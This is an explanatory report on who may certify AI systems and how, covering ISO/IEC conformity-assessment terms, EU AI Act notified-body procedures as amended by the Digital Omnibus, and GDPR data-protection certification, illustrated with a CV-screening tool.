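# Third-party compliance attestation for AI systems: who may certify, and how certificates are kept current

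## What is a compliance attestation, and who stands behind it?

A compliance attestation is a statement by an outside body that an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated legal or technical requirements. Makers of lifts, machinery and medical devices have long obtained such statements. A laboratory, inspector or certifier examines the product and issues a document, which customers and regulators consult instead of repeating the examination. The European Union applied this model to AI in its AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. The Act's main product requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including systems for hiring and education. International standards bodies have written rules for certifying how a company manages its AI work, and New York City requires employers to get outside bias audits of some hiring software.

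Much of the vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020). ISO and IEC are the two organisations that publish most international technical standards. The standard's central term, conformity assessment, means demonstrating that specified requirements are fulfilled. The requirements may come from a regulation, a standard or a technical specification, and they may apply to a product, a process, a person or an organisation. The standard does not define "compliance", and a note states that it does not address the concept. A certifier can therefore establish that an AI system conforms to a written list of requirements, but this does not establish that the system complies with the law unless the law itself links the two.

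### Who makes the claim

ISO/IEC classify assessments by the assessor's relationship to the thing being assessed. In a first-party assessment, the assessor provides that thing or is itself being assessed. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in it, as a purchaser does. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

These categories do not match the distinction between "internal" and "external". An internal audit run by an outside consultant under the developer's control is still a first-party activity. The examples of second parties include regulators who enforce product law to protect consumers, because these regulators represent users. The definition of a third party does not mention money, so a certifier may take its fee from the company it certifies. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's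 control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome, so a body can be independent without being impartial.

### Five words that people confuse

In an audit, an auditor gathers information about something and evaluates it objectively against requirements fixed in advance. Someone then reviews whether the audit work was adequate and decides whether it shows that the requirements are met. Attestation, the last step, is issuing a statement based on that decision. A company can therefore be audited and receive no attestation, either because the auditor found failures or because nobody made the final decision. A vendor that advertises its product as "audited" has not told buyers whether it met the requirements.

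Certification is attestation by a third party. A first party's attestation to its own product is called a declaration, and second-party attestation has no special name. Accreditation is also third-party attestation, but it applies only to conformity assessment bodies, which are certifiers, laboratories and inspection bodies. The accreditor attests that such a body is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific activity. Accreditors do not examine AI systems, so an AI product cannot be accredited.

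Designation is an act of government that gives a body the legal power to carry out assessments required by law. In EU product law, the designated bodies are called "notified bodies". *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes accreditation, which is a judgement about a body's skill, as the preferred way for them to prove technical competence. However, under *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008), the basic EU law on accreditation, a member state may choose bodies without accreditation if it sends the Commission and the other member states documentary evidence of their competence. A body may therefore hold either accreditation or designation alone.

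### The chain of trust

A buyer who accepts a certificate relies on several organisations, most of which the buyer will never deal with.

A compliance attestation starts with whoever writes the requirements, whether a legislature, a standards body or the owner of a private certification scheme. The writer vouches only for the content of the rules, and can change or repeal them. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the EU's rules; its preamble cites late standards and late national arrangements for conformity assessment. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring now apply from 2 December 2027. By that update, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, the one on quality management.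 A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request, and a system that conforms to it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Where no such standard exists, a certifier has to work out what the law's general wording requires of a given system.

An accreditation body vouches for the certifier's competence. Each EU member state appoints a single accreditation body, which must be non-profit and may not sell consultancy, compete with certifiers or own shares in them. It must monitor the bodies it has accredited, and restrict, suspend or withdraw an accreditation when a body loses its competence or seriously breaches its obligations. The member state must check its accreditation body regularly and correct any failings. Accreditation bodies from other countries also carry out peer evaluations of it, and the outcomes are published. Once it passes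 peer evaluation, national authorities across the EU must accept its accreditations and the certificates issued by the bodies it accredits.

Elsewhere, an accreditor's authority may rest on contracts or market acceptance instead of state appointment. Since 1 January 2026, the global organisation linking these national systems has been Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, a society registered in New Zealand that replaced two older bodies (IAF, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations*, 2026). It also relies on peer evaluation, so accreditors check one another and no final accreditor sits above them.

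The certifier vouches that a particular object, within a stated scope, met the requirements when the certifier examined it. The certifier can suspend or withdraw its certificates. The accreditor can withdraw the certifier's accreditation, and the government that designated the certifier can withdraw that designation. Accreditation is voluntary in many fields, so a certifier that loses it may still be able to issue certificates, and a buyer has to check the certifier as well as the certificate.

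The certified party vouches for its own product or conduct, and must keep doing so after the certifier has finished its work. The certifier can withdraw the certificate, and a regulator can order the product off the market where the law allows it. Relying parties include the employer buying the software, the regulator reading the file, and the job applicant whose CV the software scores. They don't vouch for anything, but they can refuse a certificate or ask for more evidence. The applicant can seldom do either, because the employer chose the software.

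### The standards for certifiers

Accreditors assess each kind of body against its own standard:

- ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, which examine products, processes, services or installations against requirements.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that audit and certify management systems. A supplement, ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO/IEC (2025) published in July 2025, adds requirements for those that certify AI management systems.
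- ISO/IEC 17024 covers bodies that certify the competence of individual people.
- ISO/IEC 17025 covers testing and calibration laboratories.
- ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services.

The accreditors have a standard of their own, ISO/IEC 17011.

Several of these standards are changing. New editions of 17020 and 17024 came out in spring 2026, according to European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards*. The new 17020 reduces the categories of independence for inspection bodies from three to two, and the new 17024 adds requirements on the use of AI in certifying people. A revision of 17065 was open for public comment until October 2026, according to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 17065* (2026). An inspection body can lose its accreditation because of a revision, without any misconduct. UKAS, the British accreditor, has announced that accreditations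 to the 2012 edition of 17020 cease to be valid on 27 March 2029, and inspection bodies that have not moved to the new edition by then can no longer claim accreditation for that work.

### What a certificate can be about

Four kinds of object matter for AI attestation. The first is a product or system, such as a specific version of a CV-ranking tool used for a specific purpose. The second is a management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which a company controls its work. The third is a data processing operation, which is something an organisation does with personal data, such as collecting CVs, scoring them and deleting them after six months. The fourth is a person, who can hold a certificate of competence, usually after an examination.

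Evidence about a management system, a model, a data processing operation or a person is only weak evidence about any of the others, though people often rely on it. An auditor of a management system checks that the company has a procedure for testing its models for bias and that staff follow it. The company can follow that procedure and still release a model that does badly, because the procedure was poor or someone with authority accepted the result. A model can also pass every test on the day even if the company has no way of noticing when the next update breaks it. Similarly, a lawful data processing operation can feed an inaccurate model, and a well-qualified compliance officer can work for a careless firm.

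Accreditors treat auditing a company's procedures and judging its products as different skills, and they don't accept the first as proof of the second. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, report which standard the European association of accreditors prefers for each EU procedure. For the AI Act's own procedure with a notified body, the association chose the product standard, 17065, because the notified body must examine technical documentation as well as the provider's quality management system. For some machinery, boats and radio equipment, where the procedure rests on the manufacturer's quality system, it often chose the management-system standard, 17021-1, but also required auditors to prove specific knowledge of the product.

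Conversely, Jacobs and colleagues also found that several product-safety procedures that the AI Act borrows from older laws involved no audit of the quality management system. The Digital Omnibus, published a week after their article, adds an assessment of that system to the borrowed procedures. This implies that approval of the product did not already cover the organisation behind it.

### An example: a CV-screening tool

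Suppose a vendor sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs, to employers in Paris and in New York City. Recruitment is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, but no outside body has to examine the tool before it is sold in Europe. The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online text of the Act's rule on conformity assessment, assigns such systems to "internal control", a procedure with no notified body. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the vendor checks its own quality management system, examines its own technical documentation against the high-risk requirements, and verifies that its development process matches that documentation. It then signs a declaration and affixes the CE marking, the "CE" symbol also found on electrical goods. The Digital Omnibus left this unchanged. The Commission has the power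 to bring in notified bodies later, after weighing how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

The vendor might also collect other documents, some because customers ask for them and one because its customers need it under New York City law.

| Attestation | Who issues it | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU declaration of conformity, with CE marking | The vendor itself | The tool, against the AI Act's high-risk requirements | Whether anyone outside the company would agree |
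| Data protection certificate under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation | An accredited certification body or a data protection authority | A named processing operation, such as storing and scoring CVs | Whether the scores are any good; what each employer does with the data |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body, accredited or not | The vendor's management system for AI | Whether this tool ranks people accurately or fairly |
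| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm | The vendor's controls over security and, if it chooses, related matters such as confidentiality | Bias, accuracy and conformity with the AI Act |
| New York City bias audit | An independent auditor, who needs no licence | Differences in outcomes by sex and by race or ethnicity | Age and disability; whether the differences are lawful |
| Certificate held by the vendor's compliance officer | A body that certifies persons | One employee's competence | Everything about the tool |

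The New York audit fits the ISO/IEC vocabulary badly because the city's law sets no passing score. The auditor reports figures but does not attest that the tool meets a fairness requirement. The CE marking is the most likely to mislead, since it looks official but, for this tool, is based on the vendor's own declaration. The vendor could hold all six documents without any outside body having measured whether the software lowers the scores of applicants over fifty.

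### Why responsibility stays with the company

A certificate is evidence that its holder meets requirements. ISO/IEC note in their definition of attestation that the assurance it conveys does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees. By contrast, under the European Union's 2008 regulation, a manufacturer that affixes the CE marking takes responsibility for the product's conformity with all applicable requirements, whether or not a notified body has examined the product. Only the manufacturer or its authorised representative may affix the mark.

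A certificate does not discharge the company's legal duty, because the certifier sees a sample of the evidence at one time and within an agreed scope, while the company decides how to build the system, when to update it and what to disclose. If it did, the company would do best to find the most lenient certifier and then stop looking for faults.

The evidence can still carry legal weight. When a provider applies a harmonised standard, the law presumes compliance with the requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so a certificate against it creates no such presumption. If the tool in the example rejected qualified women in Paris, the vendor could produce that certificate to show that it had procedures in place. The vendor would still be responsible for the tool, and the employer for the hiring decisions.

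## Who may certify an AI system under the EU AI Act?

The reason the AI Act classes a system as high-risk determines whether an outside body must examine it. One ground is the system's use, for which Annex III lists eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. The other is the system's link to a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device. According to Jacobs and colleagues, this second ground applies when the AI system is the product itself or a safety component of it, and the safety law requires a third party to assess that product.

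Article 43, which the European Commission publishes online, assigns each kind of system a procedure. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, rewrote the part on regulated products. The procedures are now these:

| System | Procedure | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring and education | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
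| Biometrics, where the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Internal control or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
| Biometrics, in all other cases | Annex VII | A notified body |
| Products under the safety laws in Annex I, Section A | The product law's own procedure, with parts of Annex VII added | Usually a notified body |

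When police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions will use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. This public regulator otherwise checks products already on sale.

### Hiring and education: the provider assesses itself

Under the Act, the vendor of a CV-ranking tool has to use internal control and cannot choose a notified body instead. Notified bodies are not required for high-risk systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, a page from the German regulator that designates notified bodies for radio equipment, incorrectly states that they must take part whenever a system is high-risk.

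Under internal control, the provider checks that its post-market monitoring, the arrangements for tracking the system after sale, matches the technical documentation, according to Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024). The provider makes this check once. Jacobs and colleagues point out that Annex VI has no equivalent of the repeated audits that a notified body carries out under Annex VII.

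The provider also decides whether its system is high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system in an Annex III area if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task and doesn't materially influence decisions. A provider that relies on this exemption must register the system in an EU database and document its reasoning, which authorities can ask to see. The Digital Omnibus kept the registration requirement but reduced the information required. A hiring vendor can therefore judge both whether the requirements apply and whether it has met them, and neither judgement needs outside review before the product goes on sale.

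### When a biometric system needs a notified body

The biometrics category covers systems that identify people remotely, sort them by their bodily features, or recognise their emotions. Providers of these systems may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, common specifications, which are technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself. If neither exists, or if the provider has applied a standard only in part, Annex VII is compulsory. If the EU has published a standard with a restriction, Annex VII is also compulsory for the restricted part.

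Following the harmonised standard on quality management does not entitle these providers to assess themselves. That standard covers Article 17, which is one of the obligations of providers, while the choice in Article 43 depends on standards for the system itself, including its data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. As Article 43 is worded, every high-risk biometric system will need a notified body until standards or common specifications cover those system requirements.

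### How a notified body examines a system

The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes an examination of both the company and the system. For the company, the provider submits its quality management documents, a list of the AI systems they cover and the technical documentation for each. The notified body then decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17. The provider files a separate application for the system it wants to sell. In each application, the provider declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, which stops it from applying to several at once and keeping the most favourable answer.

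The notified body starts by examining the provider's documents. Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may submit these on a simplified form, which the Digital Omnibus requires notified bodies to accept. Where relevant, the notified body also gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if necessary. It can require the provider to supply more evidence or run further tests, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself.

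The notified body may examine the trained model and its parameters only if it needs to do so to assess conformity, has exhausted all other reasonable means, and has made a reasoned request. This access remains subject to EU law on trade secrets and intellectual property. In most examinations, it will therefore probably rely on documents, data and test results instead.

If the system conforms, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which identifies the system and states the conclusions of the assessment and any conditions. If the system does not conform, the body must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the training data is at fault, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the notified body periodically audits the quality management system, and the provider must report changes that could affect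 compliance.

### Products that already have a safety law

Section A of Annex I now contains eleven product laws, including those on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. A manufacturer follows the procedure in the law that covers its product, and the assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. If the product also has an Annex III use, the product law's procedure takes precedence.

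To examine what this borrowing means in practice, Jacobs and colleagues tabulated the product categories for which a manufacturer may use each assessment procedure. Most of the procedures consist of standard "modules", lettered A to H, from a 2008 EU decision. Annex VII closely resembles module H1, which combines an audit of the manufacturer's full quality system with an examination of the design. But H1 is rarely available under the product laws. For example, if a toy's maker has not applied harmonised standards, a notified body examines the toy's design (module B), and the maker then checks by itself that production matches that design (module C), with no outside audit of how the company is run.

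This may be enough for a toy without AI. Jacobs and colleagues argue that it is inconclusive for a system that keeps learning after sale or is too opaque to predict, because a single inspection cannot show how the system will behave later. The assessor also has to know how the company will notice and handle changes. The argument seems right for systems that change in use, but weaker for a fixed model with a narrow task, where thorough product testing can establish more.

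The Digital Omnibus has since added a company audit, including Annex VII's periodic checks, which fixes much of what they criticised. They had also warned about the Commission's draft, which added the audit but deleted the examination of the AI system's documentation. Under module H, which relies on quality assurance alone, an AI component could then have passed without anyone examining it. The adopted text keeps the examination, including the rules on access to data and models.

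The European Union moved the machinery regulation from Section A to Section B of Annex I. Products covered by Section B follow their own sectoral law for almost everything, so Article 43 no longer governs AI in machines, and the machinery part of the Jacobs table no longer describes a route under the AI Act. The machinery regulation itself still requires a third-party check for machine-learning components with self-evolving behaviour that ensure safety functions.

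The Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements for systems and its duty to have a quality management system. However, the Digital Omnibus does not require the Commission to copy Annex VII's audit of that quality system. A machine maker can choose modules B and C, which contain no such audit, so the gap that Jacobs and colleagues found may remain in machinery.

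Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by a notified body if it applies harmonised standards. The original Act left unclear whether such a law "requires" third-party assessment, and so whether the AI system is high-risk. On a strict reading, the system is not high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues argued that it must be, because Article 43 regulates this option for high-risk systems and that rule would otherwise have no purpose. The Digital Omnibus supports their reading by stating that a product's high-risk classification does not remove the manufacturer's choice of procedure. To use the option, the manufacturer must also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Those standards are still missing, so the option is of little use for now.

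A gap remains for custom-made medical devices. Medical device law exempts most of them from third-party assessment, even some in its highest risk class, so AI in the exempt devices never becomes high-risk under the AI Act. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made diagnostic software whose errors could kill a patient, and think lawmakers probably overlooked the case. The Digital Omnibus left this gap open and narrowed the high-risk group. Features used only for convenience or performance no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A product also falls outside the high-risk group if it needs third-party assessment only for reasons other than health and safety, such as interference with radio signals.

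### What a notified body must show

Article 31 of the EU AI Act sets the conditions a body must meet before a government can designate it. The body must be a legal entity established in an EU member state. It must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of the provider's competitors, and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, although the body may use such systems in its own operations. They also may not sell consultancy that could compromise their judgement, so a firm that helps a vendor prepare its documentation cannot then certify that vendor's system.

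A notified body may use subcontractors, but it must have enough in-house expertise to evaluate their work. It must have administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff permanently available, with experience of the relevant types of AI system, of data, and of the Act's requirements. Its staff are bound by professional secrecy, except towards the notifying authorities of its own country. It must carry liability insurance unless the member state assumes the liability or is itself responsible for the assessment. It must also take part in the relevant standards work, directly or through a representative, or keep itself informed about it.

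The Act does not name a standard for proving all this. The European accreditors prefer ISO/IEC 17065, but their preference is not binding, and Jacobs and colleagues report that neither the EU nor any member state has set a standard for Annex VII.

### From application to notification

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 30* give the steps:

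1. The body applies to the notifying authority of the member state in which it is established. It specifies the assessments it wants to perform and the types of AI system it can judge. It attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one, or else documents showing that it meets Article 31.
2. The authority assesses the body, or the member state gives this work to its national accreditation body. The people who decide on notification must be different from those who did the assessment, and the authority may not sell certification or commercial advice.
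3. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states of the body and the scope of its competence.
4. The Commission and the member states can object, within two weeks if the body is accredited and within two months if it relies on other evidence. If nobody objects, the body may start work. If somebody does, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether the authorisation is justified.

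Accreditation is optional, but it shortens the wait by about six weeks, and the authority doesn't have to assemble proof of competence for 26 other governments.

The Digital Omnibus simplifies designation for bodies that work under the product laws in Section A. A body seeking designation under both the AI Act and a product law can file a single application and undergo one joint assessment, provided the product law has such a procedure. The regulation names the two medical device laws as examples. A body with designations under several product laws applies only once under the AI Act, and that designation covers all of them. The authority that handles the product law also handles the joint application, unless the member state chooses another.

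### What a designation covers

A notified body may assess only the types of system for which it holds a designation. The Digital Omnibus added a list of codes, Annex XIV, to define that scope:

- AIP codes identify the product law. AIP 0106, for instance, stands for radio equipment, which is point 6 of Section A. There is no AIP 0101, because machinery used to be point 1.
- AIB codes identify the biometric use: 0201 for remote identification, 0202 for categorisation and 0203 for emotion recognition.
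- AIH codes identify the technology. They separate rule-based systems from machine learning, divide machine learning by the kind of data, and give generative AI a code of its own (0301). A code for emerging technologies (0401) includes agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy.

A testing company that wants to assess software that identifies people from camera footage would apply for AIB 0201 (remote identification) and AIH 0204 (machine learning that processes images and video). With that scope, it could not assess a system that identifies people by voice, since audio has a different technology code (AIH 0202), or software that reads emotions from faces, which has its own AIB code. If the vendor rebuilt the identification software on a generative model, the testing company would also need AIH 0301. A buyer who sees a notified body's name on a certificate should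 therefore also check which codes that body holds.

Annex XIV has no code for hiring, education or any other Annex III use outside biometrics, so no body can be designated to assess a CV-ranking tool as such. A certifier that sells hiring vendors an "AI Act certificate" is therefore selling a private opinion, even if it is designated to assess other systems.

### Existing notified bodies and the January 2028 deadline

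Under the amended Article 43, notified bodies for medical devices, lifts or radio equipment may already assess AI systems in those products against the Act's system requirements, without waiting for a designation under the Act. They may do so only if the assessment behind their existing notification covered four parts of Article 31: independence, the ban on conflicting work, professional competence, and staff with knowledge of AI and data. The last of these may exclude many bodies, because one designated for lifts ten years ago is unlikely to have evidence that anyone tested its knowledge of machine learning.

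These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. It is unclear what happens to a body that applies in time but has no decision by that date. The article sets only a deadline for the application, while the preamble describes the interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. If the power does end after 18 months, it will end about six months before the AI rules for these products begin to apply, on 2 August 2028. It would then help manufacturers who want an early assessment, but not those who need one in the months just before the rules start, when demand is likely to be highest.

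### When the AI Office is responsible

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, is responsible for the third-party assessment of some systems. These are systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or corporate group that developed the model, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office has this role only where Article 43 already requires a third party. The rule for model-based systems excludes regulated products, so it will mostly concern biometrics, such as an emotion recognition service from a company that also trains the underlying model.

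The Commission must delegate the assessment to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body performs it badly. The provider applies to the Commission and no longer chooses its own assessor. This removes one reason for an assessor to be lenient, the hope that the same client will choose it again. The provider still pays the notified body directly.

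### Which dates apply

The Digital Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI. These sections contain the classification rules, the requirements for systems and the obligations of providers and users. They apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products.

Articles 43 and 44, on assessment procedures and certificates, are in Section 5, which the postponement does not mention. KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from a German body for workplace safety standards, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date. Read literally, then, both articles have applied since that day. The rules on designating notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur. The procedures for assessing high-risk systems therefore apply before the rules that make a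 system high-risk, so no provider has to go through Article 43 yet.

Many systems will never have to be certified, because the Act will apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble, if one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030. These rules give companies that want to avoid a notified body a reason to release their products early.

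### Whether there will be enough notified bodies

Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, doubts that the new dates leave enough time. Before the Digital Omnibus was finally adopted, it complained that almost two years had passed largely unused while its members waited for national designation procedures. It expected those procedures to open only after further EU and national legislation, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess the devices before August 2028. Team-NB predicted bottlenecks and differences between countries, and said that under current policies the Act's implementation for medical devices would fail.

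Team-NB's forecast is not neutral, because its members would benefit from an easier path to designation. But the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, a law that the Commission proposed, also attributes the problem to late national arrangements. The two sides differ on whether the extra time is sufficient. The preamble presents the later dates as giving providers enough time to adapt, and states that the single application should speed up designation. Team-NB's timetable is more persuasive because it is based on the order of the steps. A manufacturer cannot begin a certification until a body exists to perform it, and the interim power may run out before the deadline.

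Delays in standards make the shortage of notified bodies worse. Until the standards are available, biometric providers cannot assess their own systems and manufacturers cannot use the exemptions in their product laws, so more systems need a notified body when few bodies may be available. Each examination also takes more work without an agreed technical test.

Two European drafts address parts of this problem. *prEN 18286*, published by the Greek standards body ELOT, sets out quality management for providers and treats quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements that apply to them. A companion draft, *prEN 18285*, is for assessors. VDE, a German technology association, describes it as a framework specifying the phases of an assessment, the evidence needed for each requirement, and the division of work between provider and notified body. It should make two notified bodies more likely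 to reach the same verdict on the same system, but it will not supply the missing technical standards for accuracy or data quality.

The shortage also affects AI systems used in hiring and education, because the Commission has to consider the capacity of notified bodies before it requires third-party assessment of those systems. As long as notified bodies struggle to handle medical devices and biometrics, the Commission has a legal reason to keep letting the makers of CV-ranking tools assess their own systems.

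## Who may certify that an AI system handles personal data lawfully?

The vendor of a CV-ranking tool can pay an outside body to certify how the tool handles applicants' data, although no notified body can examine the tool under the AI Act. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, created these voluntary certificates. The holder can be a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, or a processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf.

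### How a certifier gets its authority

The GDPR does not restrict who may write the criteria that a certifier checks. The owners of existing schemes include the testing company TÜV NORD and the accounting firm BDO, according to *Certificeringsmekanismer og databeskyttelsesmærkninger og -mærker*, the Danish edition of a public register kept by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB brings together the national data protection authorities.

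A public authority then approves the criteria. According to *Article 42 Certification*, this is either a national data protection authority or the EDPB. A national authority approves a national scheme after the EDPB has given its opinion. If the EDPB approves the criteria, they can lead to a common certification, the European Data Protection Seal. The best-known seal is Europrivacy, owned by the European Centre for Certification and Privacy (ECCP) in Luxembourg.

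The EDPB approves only the certification criteria. Its *Opinion 14/2026 on the Europrivacy certification criteria* (2026) states that the Board may ask how a certifier will evaluate applicants, but that its approval does not extend to those methods. Two certifiers could therefore test the same approved criterion with different rigour, unless their accreditors notice the difference.

Article 43 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) lets each member state decide whether certifiers are accredited by the data protection authority, the national accreditation body, or both. The national accreditation body must apply ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, and extra requirements set by the data protection authority. Accreditation lasts at most five years.

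In France, the national accreditation body, COFRAC, accredits certifiers. Under the *Accreditation Requirements* of CNIL, the French data protection authority, a certifier may issue certificates before it is accredited, provided COFRAC has accepted its application as admissible. The certifier then has 12 months to complete the accreditation process.

An accredited certifier or the data protection authority itself can issue the certificate. A certifier must inform the authority beforehand and give its reasons. To issue Europrivacy certificates, it also needs authorisation from ECCP, the scheme's owner.

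### What Malta requires of certifiers

Malta's authority published its extra requirements in July 2025. The Information and Data Protection Commissioner's *Additional Accreditation Requirements for Certification Bodies* (2025) obliges a certifier to have both technical and legal staff:

| Staff | Qualification | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Technical evaluators | Bachelor's-level qualification, protected professional title or significant professional experience | Two years in technical data protection, plus experience of audits or similar procedures |
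| Technical decision-makers | The same | Two years in technical data protection |
| Legal evaluators | Eight semesters of law and a master's degree or equivalent | Two years in data protection law, plus experience of audits or similar procedures |
| Legal decision-makers | The same | "Significant" experience in data protection law, with no number of years |

Outside experts may help with the evaluation if they meet the same conditions, but they may not take part in the decision. CNIL is more flexible about degrees and accepts five years' work in data protection instead. It is stricter about audit experience, requiring evaluators to have taken part in at least two full audits in the previous three years. Internal audits count, so an evaluator need not have worked on a third-party audit.

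Neither list of qualifications mentions machine learning. Malta requires expertise in whatever the certifier is evaluating, and France tells certifiers to define the skills a particular technology calls for. Whether the evaluator of an AI system understands how models are trained therefore depends on the certifier's judgement and on how closely the accreditor checks it.

Malta requires separate evidence of independence, particularly about the certifier's funding. The certifier must have no relevant connection with the applicant, such as common ownership. France also bars any business relationship between the two in the previous two years, apart from certification. Both countries let the applicant pay for the certification.

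The Maltese certifier must also report each application to the authority when it arrives. Just before issuing a certificate, it sends the authority its draft approval with a summary of the evaluation, and checks with the applicant that no regulator or court is investigating the processing in question. It must open its evaluation files on request and obey an order to refuse or withdraw a certificate. However, the Commissioner states that receiving the draft does not amount to supervision, and the authority does not commit to reviewing the drafts it receives.

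The certifier may take into account an applicant's existing certification of the same processing, but it needs the full evaluation report and must still check for itself whether the processing meets the criteria.

Other countries' requirements are broadly similar, partly because the authorities work from common EDPB guidelines. The authorities also seem to borrow from each other, since one passage of the Maltese document gives the Belgian authority the right to see a certifier's management records.

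### A certificate covers a processing operation

A GDPR certificate can cover only processing operations, although the standard that certifiers follow also applies to products and services. A company therefore cannot be certified as a whole. Europrivacy advises applicants to start with their most important processing and add more over time.

A vendor cannot simply have its software certified. TechGDPR's *Data protection digest 17 Aug* (2026) reports guidance from the Croatian authority, AZOP, that a certificate may name a product only if it clearly identifies the processing operations involved. The certificate must also state the scope of the assessment and the product's version. AZOP warns against confusing these certificates with those for information security management or for the competence of data protection officers.

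A certificate can cover just a small part of a company's data processing. Europrivacy's *Certificate details* (2026) describes a certificate from May 2026 held by a company in Bonn that collects licence and replanting fees for protected plant varieties. It covers only the personal data that the company processes to issue one type of document about harvested crops, and excludes other processing such as payroll. The certifier is Hungarian, and the certificate cites the Hungarian authority's accreditation requirements, so an applicant does not have to use a certifier from its own country.

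### Training, fine-tuning and use

An AI system usually involves several processing operations, and often several controllers. In an opinion on AI models, the EDPB (2024) distinguished a development phase, which includes collecting data and training, from a deployment phase, which covers all use of the model. Fine-tuning, meaning further training for a particular task, can occur in either. For a CV-ranking tool built on another company's language model, the operations might look like this:

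| Operation | Personal data | Likely controller |
|---|---|---|
| Training the language model | Web pages that mention real people | The model's developer |
| Fine-tuning it to rank applicants | Past applications and hiring decisions | The vendor, perhaps jointly with employers that supplied the data |
| Ranking new applicants | New CVs and their scores | The employer, with the vendor as processor |

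The vendor could obtain a certificate for the third operation by showing that it stores CVs securely, follows the employer's instructions and deletes the files on time. That certificate would not establish that the developer had a legal basis for collecting the web pages, or that the vendor had one for using old applications. If the vendor later used the new CVs to improve its model, it would be processing them for a new purpose. Europrivacy's current criteria require a separate check that such further processing is lawful and compatible with the original purpose.

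The EDPB warns that an applicant must be fully responsible for ensuring that the certified processing meets every obligation the scheme covers. If the vendor and an employer decide together how to use past applications, their agreement may divide those obligations so that neither can qualify alone.

The choice of scheme also depends on the applicant's role. The register lists the French Lexing scheme for controllers only and the EuroPriSe seal for processors only. An employer and its vendor might therefore need certificates from different schemes, although Europrivacy accepts both roles.

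### Personal data inside a trained model

The EDPB held that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case. Data protection law may therefore still apply to a model after training, even if its developer argues that the model contains only numbers.

A model fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to imitate that person cannot be anonymous, because its purpose is to provide information about them. A model with no such purpose may still retain personal data in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Under the EDPB's test, a model is not anonymous if anyone could obtain information about identifiable people in the training data by means "reasonably likely to be used", whether through a deliberate attack or by accident in ordinary use.

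The EDPB addressed this opinion to authorities, but it also affects certifiers. If a CV-ranking model has memorised parts of old applications, the vendor still holds those data after deleting the original files. A certifier that checks only the database would miss them. It would need evidence of attempts to extract training data from the model, for instance by membership inference, in which a tester tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in the training set. A good result may not last, because researchers keep finding better attacks. Malta's requirements include changes in the state of the art among the events a certifier must consider after certification.

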